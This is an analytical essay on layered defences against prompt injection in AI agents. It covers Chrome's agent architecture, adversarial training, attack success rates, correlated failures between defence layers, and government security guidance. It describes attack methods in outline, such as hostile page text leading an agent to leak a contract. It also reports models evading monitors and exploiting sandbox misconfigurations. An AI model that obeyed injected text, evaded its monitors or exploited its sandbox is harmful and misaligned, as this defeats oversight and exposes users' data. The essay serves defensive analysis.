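Google has described its browser agent's layers in enough detail to follow a request through them. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the design limits an agent to the origins (roughly, websites) its task requires. Suppose a user has a confidential contract open in one tab and shares that tab with the agent. The user asks the agent to find a supplier's current price, compare it with the contract and send the result to a colleague through the company's web chat.

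1. A gating function decides which origins are relevant. The supplier's site goes into a read-only set. The chat site goes into a second set, where the agent may also click and type. The gating function never receives web content, so hostile text on a page can't influence it directly.
2. The planning model proposes the address of the price page. Ordinary code checks that the address is already publicly known, much as OpenAI's Safe Url does.
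3. Chrome loads the page but withholds embedded content from unrelated origins, such as advertisements.
4. The planning model reads what remains, with spotlighting to make it favour the user's instructions. An injection classifier examines the page at the same time and can stop the agent from acting on it.
5. The planning model proposes an action, such as typing a message. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives metadata about the action and not the raw page. If it vetoes the action, the planning model gets feedback and can try again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.
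6. The agent asks the user to approve the message before sending it.

A work log shows each step, and the user can stop the agent at any time.

If hostile text on the supplier's page got past the classifier, it might lead the planning model to paste the contract into a form on the attacker's website. That site is not in the writable set, so Chrome would block the action unless the gating function admitted it. An attacker with an account on the company's chat service would be more likely to succeed, because the agent may already type there and only the critic and the user's approval would remain as safeguards.

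How well the critic could catch this depends on whether "metadata" includes the text of a message, which Parker doesn't specify. The critic can't detect contract terms in a message without seeing its text, but showing it the text exposes it to words written by a model that has just read a hostile page. AgentVisor's judge has the same problem because it receives short summaries of tool outputs.

Some of the boundaries are also weaker than they first appear. Chrome can enforce the origin sets in code, but a model helps choose what goes in them, because a variant of the critic decides whether a new origin is relevant. The first release tracked only the writable set, so it didn't separately limit what the agent could read. The confirmation requirement is firm for banking and medical sites, which Chrome identifies by checking the address against a fixed list. Chrome also asks the user before the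 agent signs in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. For purchases and messages, however, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes two more layers in the business version. Data loss prevention covers the agent's actions as well as the employee's, and the agent inherits the employee's access rules, so it can't open a file that the employee can't. This access is still much broader than least privilege, because a hijacked agent could open anything the employee can, within the sites that the task allows.

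Neither article gives an attack success rate for the complete stack. Parker says Google measures this rate continuously with automated attacks on test sites, and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. A published rate would help a company decide how much to let the agent do unsupervised.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Training is the only layer that applies in every product that uses the model, including to tools that a sandbox doesn't cover. It also adds no model calls when the agent runs.

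Google fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated injections that tried to obtain sensitive information in realistic scenarios, teaching it to ignore the planted instructions and complete the user's original request. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this model hardening and reports that it substantially lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks. This is an advantage over the classifiers tested on AgentDojo, which cut task completion sharply.

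The tests behind such claims can be demanding. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that its attacker doesn't know the conversation in advance, so a single injection has to extract private details from many conversations. In one method, an attacking model proposes injections and improves them using a probability score that the target returns. Another, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, generates several attempts, discards the weak ones and develops the rest, without needing to know how the model works.

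SecurityWeek reports that in Google's tests of an email scenario, this second method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had the new training. The two generations differ in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole drop.

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for finding attacks. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist those attacks while still completing legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own test, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra.

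On an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the improvement between the same two models was only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. One likely reason is that the internal test also uses GPT-Red, so Astra had already been trained against that kind of attacker. Gray Swan's attacks may also be harder to resist. Either way, the internal result doesn't reliably predict how Astra would do against an attacker with different methods.

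Ye and colleagues' explanation would predict this gap. More training examples widen the range of attacks a model resists, but no finite set can cover every way of phrasing an instruction, so training cannot guarantee that a model will resist every attack.

### Results from recent system cards

A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) summarises those for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the later Claude Opus 5. The table also includes OpenAI's results. Its two Gray Swan rates for OpenAI are each the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the attack goals.

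| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
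| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections | Average per attempt | 0.21% |

These attack success rates are for models older than GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in November, but they show a clear downward trend. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

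Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting. It resisted every coding attack but failed in most of the computer-use tests once the attacker had 200 tries. Safeguards helped, though more than half of the attacks still eventually succeeded. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

Agents can also leak data because they misunderstand a task. OpenAI tested its models in simulated email, messaging and sales applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The confirmation policy reduced the share of relevant tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol exfiltrated data from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra's exfiltration rate did not measurably change (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it), but its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

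### Competitions and outside benchmarks

Gray Swan's benchmark comes from its IPI Arena, a red-teaming contest on indirect prompt injection. The version OpenAI used has 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first months of 2026. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, and their goals include stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorised payments.

Claude models have done best in the published results. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on the benchmark, which The Decoder puts at 2.6% after 15 attempts. Opus 5 later reached 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

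A benchmark made from old attacks is easier for a model to withstand than a live contest. The attacks that OpenAI used date from months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. CAISI's earlier tests showed how much adapting attacks to a model can raise their success rate. Attackers can do this in a live contest, and in the one that CAISI described, every model failed at least once.

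PromptArmor runs a newer benchmark of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The benchmark generates its attacks from real ones that PromptArmor's researchers have found. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes it as the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, a version of Google's current model. If that is right, Gemini 4 is much harder to hijack than the 2025 models were, but its perfect scores on other benchmarks are partly due to easier tests. PromptArmor sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a working attack is still evidence of one.

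### Why the rates can't be ranked

OpenAI's 0.21% looks far better than the 57.1% for Opus 4.6 with safeguards. But the first is an average per attempt and the second counts success at any point in 200 attempts. If Astra's attempts were independent, a 0.21% chance on each would add up to:

1 − 0.9979²⁰⁰ ≈ 34%

Real attempts are not independent, so this isn't an estimate for Astra. It only shows that a tiny rate per attempt can become a large one over many attempts.

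The tests also give models different tasks. OpenAI built one environment to tempt agents into using a message board that contained instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs there, compared with 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's standard test. Astra followed none. A company can therefore get very different rates for the same model by changing the environment. Between companies, the attacks and often the safeguards differ as well.

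The Gray Swan rates are the closest thing to a common scale. With 15 attempts allowed, Opus 5's rate is 2.0% and Astra's is 8.5%, a difference large enough to suggest that Opus 5 resists these attacks better. To confirm this, an evaluator would have to run the same attacks on both models with equivalent safeguards. Very small differences mean little. Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8%, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

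A particular company's chance of losing data differs from these rates because it also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can reach. TechRepublic makes the same distinction about OpenAI's figures, which count successful attempts in test environments.

### Whether layers fail on the same attacks

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

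0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, which is 100 times as many, and the second and third layers add nothing. The individual miss rates don't show which case applies.

Even a small shared weakness dominates the result. Say that 2% of attacks beat every layer and that failures on the other 98% are independent. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of that 98%. The share that gets past all three is then:

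0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

This is about 20 times the independent figure. It also assumes that attackers pick their attacks at random, but someone who finds one of the 2% can keep using it.

Measuring how much two layers' failures overlap requires testing both layers on the same attacks and counting what both miss, which Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts allows. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. People caught six of those, compared with the roughly 16 expected from their overall refusal rate if the two layers' failures had been independent. Together the layers missed 10.4% of the dangerous commands, compared with 9.5% if their failures had been independent and 11.0% if people had caught none of the commands the classifier missed. The measured rate is a little closer to 11.0%, perhaps because the commands the classifier missed also looked routine to people.

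VIGIL's results, by contrast, suggest that rewriting and the action check fail together less often than they would by chance. Based on Qwen3-max's results with either layer removed, about 2.2% of attacks in ordinary content would get past both if their failures were independent. The measured rate with both in place was 0.3%. The two layers do different jobs, so each may be good at catching what the other misses.

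However, VIGIL was tested only against fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for one attack that gets past every layer. EchoLeak got past both Microsoft's classifier and its link filter with one email. SecurityBrief UK reports that in Google's tests, individual defences sharply reduced basic attacks but did worse against adaptive ones. For Opus 4.6, the safeguards reduced the success rate of computer-use attacks by only about a quarter after 200 attempts.

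The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the figure that assumes the layers fail independently is reasonable for copied attacks on layers that work differently, and far too optimistic against a persistent attacker. A second model from the same family is a particular worry because similar models may miss the same attacks. Chrome's planning model and critic are both built on Gemini, but the critic doesn't see the web page, which should make their failures less alike.

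Separate models can also become less independent if the main model works against them. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor, but an attacker who took over the model through an injection could try telling it to evade its monitors too.

Deterministic layers are the least likely to share a model's mistakes. An attacker's best response is to avoid them by using a route the agent is already allowed to use, such as the company's chat service. The code then has nothing to block, and protecting the contract depends on a classifier, a critic and a person who may have approved 50 prompts that day.

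## Government recommendations compared with industry designs

In non-binding guidance, government agencies recommend most of the security layers that AI companies build. The agencies disagree with the companies mainly about which jobs agents should do at all, and with one another about which layer should come first.

### The three main documents

| Document | Issuer and date | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
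| *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* | UK NCSC, 8 December 2025 | Cyber security professionals |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six agencies from five countries, 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
| *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* | US NSA, 20 May 2026 | US national security and defence organisations |

The NCSC document is a blog post by one technical director, David C, and deals only with prompt injection. The joint guidance better reflects the NCSC's official position. The NCSC wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada and New Zealand. The NSA and the NCSC are therefore each responsible, alone or jointly, for two of the three documents.

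The NSA wrote its sheet for national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, but lets others share it. The NSA offers its advice without warranty, and the six agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on their own guidance.

All five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but their advice also draws on a European source. David C aligned the post's recommendations with a baseline standard for AI security from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and the six agencies list ETSI's requirements as further reading. The baseline covers AI models and systems in general.

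### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST, the US standards institute, has published questions, plans and drafts about agent security, but no finished set of controls for agents. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI (2026), asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agent systems. In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.

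In February NIST launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the programme's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The identity work has so far produced a series of blog posts. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October.

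A control overlay would probably be the most useful result for a company with an office assistant. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply to most of their own systems, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page listed a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft of either agent overlay. Once finished, the agent overlays could have more influence than the other documents because federal agencies already use the catalogue.

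The term "super intelligence" in the title means the same thing as "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI".

In November NIST (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that focuses on agents. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary.

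*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an October document from NIST, NSA and CISA, comes closer to operational advice. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies say these may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The three agencies recommend limiting network access to a strict allow list where possible and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic disclosed.

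The practices cover what NIST, NSA and CISA call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. If hostile text on the supplier's page made the office assistant send out the contract, the leak would not be a control incident. It would presumably still meet NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers any unlawful breach of confidentiality.

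Distinguishing an agent that misbehaves on its own from one that an attacker has hijacked makes sense for repairs, because the two need different remedies. The distinction is less helpful in the first hours of an investigation, when nobody may know which happened.

### Nine controls side by side

| Control | NSA | Six agencies | NCSC post | Company designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filtering | Inspect each output before the next step | Injection filters, checks on tool responses | Makes attacks harder but can't stop them | Classifiers, marking of outside text, link removal |
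| Flow tracking | Restrict parameters of unclear origin | Record sources in logs | Drop privileges to those of the text's source | Site limits in Chrome, research systems such as FIDES and CaMeL |
| Egress limits | Filtering proxy or DLP | DLP tuned to agents | Not named | Allow lists, Safe Url, Lockdown Mode |
| Sandboxing | Isolate every tool | Isolate agents and test them in sandboxes | Not named | Sandboxes for coding agents |
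| Permissions | Least privilege | Least privilege, checked at every request | No privileged tools for a model reading strangers' text | Site limits, short-lived credentials |
| Human approval | No recommendation | Required for high-impact actions | Not named | Confirmation prompts, some replaced by a classifier |
| Signing | Messages between components | Commands and task definitions | Not named | Not described |
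| Logging | Every call, with parameters and identities | All operations, including internal reasoning | Enough to spot suspicious activity | Work logs, monitoring |
| Model training | Not named | Adversarial training examples | Reduces risk but doesn't separate data from instructions | A main layer |

"Not named" doesn't mean that an agency rejects a control. For example, David C's post is short, and egress limits and sandboxes are both examples of the deterministic safeguards it recommends.

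The gap in the NSA's column is more surprising, because the NSA criticises MCP products in which a trusted server can gain new capabilities without the user's consent. Yet it does not recommend that organisations have a person approve tool calls or changes to tools. A reader would have to get that advice from the joint guidance, which the NSA cites.

The agencies offer least on flow tracking. The six agencies want logs to show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and they want agents to cite the origin of key parts of their answers. These records help investigators after a leak but don't prevent it. David C refers readers to the CaMeL paper and the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. None of the three documents describes labels that record who may read a piece of data. Those labels are the part of information-flow control that would keep the contract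 from an outsider.

### Low-risk tasks only

Governments and companies differ most on which tasks agents should be used for. The six agencies write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise against ever giving an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

Companies sell agents for this kind of work. Microsoft 365 Copilot reads company email, Codex and Claude Code run commands on developers' machines, and Chrome's agent can make purchases. The NSA notes that businesses in finance, law and software development already use MCP in production.

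The office assistant would fail the agencies' test because the contract is confidential. A version that passed could fetch the supplier's public price and send it to the colleague, who would then check the contract. Removing private data under Meta's Rule of Two results in the same design. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. A short script that copies the price into a spreadsheet every morning would handle much of this task, and it could not follow instructions in the page's text.

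The rule may be less strict than the word "only" suggests. In their conclusion, the six agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that other tasks may follow. They recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. They also specify controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. The most reasonable reading is that low-risk work is the limit until standards and test methods mature, and that the stricter controls are for organisations that use agents for riskier work.

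Even so, the advice doesn't fit easily with the NSA's sheet from less than three weeks later. The NSA addresses organisations that use MCP "in high-stakes or production environments" and advises them on separating tools that handle health records or national security information. An agency can advise against something and explain how to do it more safely without contradicting itself. But a defence contractor that read only the NSA's sheet could easily conclude that sensitive work is acceptable with the right controls.

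The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't define a low-risk task. This classification is sensible but works poorly for chains of calls. Looking up a price and sending a message to a colleague are each low-risk by all three measures, but giving one agent both tools and the contract creates a risk.

The red-teaming competition that CAISI described is good evidence for caution, because attackers hijacked every model in it. The companies can answer that their newest models are much harder to hijack. That improvement matters for mistakes a company can reverse, but it is less reassuring for confidential documents, because one successful attack is enough to leak a document and nobody can recall it afterwards.

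The rule's main weakness is that it treats all agents alike. An assistant that can message only one named colleague, with the recipient fixed in code before it reads anything, is much safer with the contract than one that can contact anyone. A better rule would probably allow an agent to handle more sensitive data when the deterministic limits around it are stronger. The agencies recommend such limits, but their rule on tasks is the same for organisations that already have them. They accept that caution has drawbacks, and ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

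### Which layer comes first

The NSA argues that established defences do not adequately address the risks of agents, but most of the defences it recommends are established ones. It says readers can follow most of its advice using ordinary tools such as reverse proxies, firewalls and application sandboxes. This is probably because its readers run agents built on somebody else's model. They can't retrain the model, but they do control their own networks, servers and credentials.

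Established controls also suit the attacks that criminals have carried out. The NSA recommends putting MCP servers through an organisation's strictest code audit, avoiding unmaintained projects, and keeping an inventory of every server with its version and patch history. It also urges caution about letting agents discover new tools on their own unless the tools' source is verified. The six agencies also recommend a registry of trusted components, because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of legitimate ones.

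An audit might have exposed the email-copying function in the fake Postmark server. An inventory would have helped companies find the copies of the package that stayed on their machines after the developer deleted it. Better model training would not have helped, since the agent worked correctly.

Companies put more effort into training and classifiers. They control the model, so an improvement there reaches every customer without anyone configuring a proxy. The six agencies also recommend training agents on synthetic attacks and exposing them to the inputs they are most uncertain about. They suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out, similar to the critic in Chrome.

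David C is the only one of these authors who ranks the layers, telling developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that constrain what a system can do and to rely less on keeping malicious text away from the model. The argument starts from the worst case, in which a successful injection lets the attacker directly use every tool the model can call. A developer can apply this to the office assistant by asking what a stranger could do with its messaging tool. If a stranger could send the contract anywhere, the developer should restrict the recipients before spending money on a filter.

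Tests support this order, because adaptive attacks defeated most filters but not Progent, which restricts tool calls. But deterministic limits also make agents less useful, and FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. David C doesn't discuss this drawback but concedes that an LLM may be the wrong choice for some systems, a conclusion that a company selling a general-purpose assistant has an obvious reason to resist.

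One item in the joint guidance is hard to reconcile with David C's argument. The six agencies recommend that LLM agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are when making decisions, and that prompts contain a clear hierarchy of instructions. Both measures rely on the model to keep track of who wrote what, which Ye and colleagues found models do badly. The advice would be stronger if it called for the host to record the trust level and ordinary code to check it, as in FIDES.

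### Deny lists, signatures and approval

The six agencies' joint guidance recommends deny lists of things an agent may not do, and groups them with safety policies enforced at a tool's interface. David C warns developers to be wary of "deny-listing", but that warning is about lists of phrases to block in incoming text.

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why restricting an agent's actions is stronger than filtering phrases. A company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to clear the firewall logs during the same job, and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. A phrase filter would probably miss the request because it sounds like routine maintenance. A rule against deleting logs would block the action however the insider phrased the request.

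Lists of actions can also have gaps. An agent that can't use a file-deletion tool can still delete files if it can run scripts. The six agencies also recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions, which is safer because it blocks anything its author didn't consider.

The word "signatures" also covers different controls. The NSA wants components to sign the messages they exchange. The six agencies want signatures on authorised commands and integrity checks on the definition of a task. This second use could help against injection. If the office assistant's policy service accepted only tasks signed on the user's behalf, text on the supplier's page could not start a new task. The text could still corrupt a signed task, for instance by supplying a recipient if the user had not named one.

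Governments and companies disagree about human approval. The six agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, including network egress, whereas Anthropic has made a classifier the default reviewer of Claude Code's commands. By the agencies' standard, a person should approve the connections that the classifier now approves. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that the person would usually have approved them too.

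The agencies suggest that several agents should agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person should also approve those with high stakes. This allows a compromise in which a company could let a classifier handle routine requests to known sites and have staff review riskier ones, such as sending a confidential file to a new recipient. The agents that vote should preferably run on different models, or they may all miss the same attack.

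### Evidence for the recommendations

None of the three main documents estimates how many leaks its advice would prevent. The six agencies offer a partial explanation. They describe existing tests of agents as sensitive to small changes in meaning, dependent on the scenario and only partly representative of real use. In their view, these limits make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They add that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

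These are fair reasons not to publish a single number, and they apply equally to the rates that companies publish, but they are weaker reasons not to test at all. Government testers at CAISI have already measured how often attackers can hijack an agent. Their figures measure a model's weakness, not how much protection a company gains from a filtering proxy, DLP software or signed messages.

An agency could test each control it recommends by running the same attacks on one agent with and without the control, and by counting how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. The task count matters because the agencies recommend dozens of measures, and a company that can implement only five has little guidance on which to choose. David C's ranking helps, but it is based on an argument about how LLMs work rather than a comparison of results.

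Companies, by contrast, publish many rates, but they choose the tests and mostly report on their own models and safeguards. Buyers therefore have numbers for the layers the seller controls, but only reasoned advice for the layers they have to build themselves.

### Industry bodies, implementers and critics

Industry groups have tried to turn such advice into checklists, including OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. In a personal blog post, *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Trent (2026) compares this list with the joint guidance and finds that the two reinforce each other. The first risk is that untrusted content, including tool outputs and messages from other agents, can hijack an agent's goal. Trent's first remedy is to separate the system's instructions from all external data. If David C is right, prompts alone can't enforce that separation,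 so developers would need code around the model to do it.

The six agencies recommend using OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to identify threats. They caution that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications focus on weaknesses in LLMs and may miss attacks that only agents face. OWASP's newer list for agents, which the agencies include in their further reading, presumably covers some of those attacks.

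The NSA also cites guidance on MCP from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. According to the NSA, CoSAI raises closely related concerns about the scope of agents' access, trust boundaries and misuse. CoSAI's members include large AI companies, so its guidance partly reflects the industry's view of its own products.

Every agency recommends some version of least privilege, the standard answer to agents with too many privileges. But an agent's usefulness often comes from working across email, files and business systems, so each permission a security chief removes also removes something the agent could do. The documents mostly leave this trade-off to the people who have to apply their recommendations. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs struggling to update basic security practice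 for over-privileged agents.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response for cloud systems, and so has a commercial interest in companies preparing for attacks.

The criticism is probably aimed at the October key practices, and if so, it is only partly fair. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly and give outsiders a way to report harm. But the practices are voluntary and written for the organisation that runs the agent. A company whose systems the agent enters may have to rely on that organisation to notice and report the intrusion.

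David C also warns that no commercial product can remove the risk of prompt injection, so buyers should distrust any vendor that promises to stop it and prefer one that can explain how its product reduces the risk. The post compares the present with the early years of SQL injection, when companies built databases into their websites before learning to defend them. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches.
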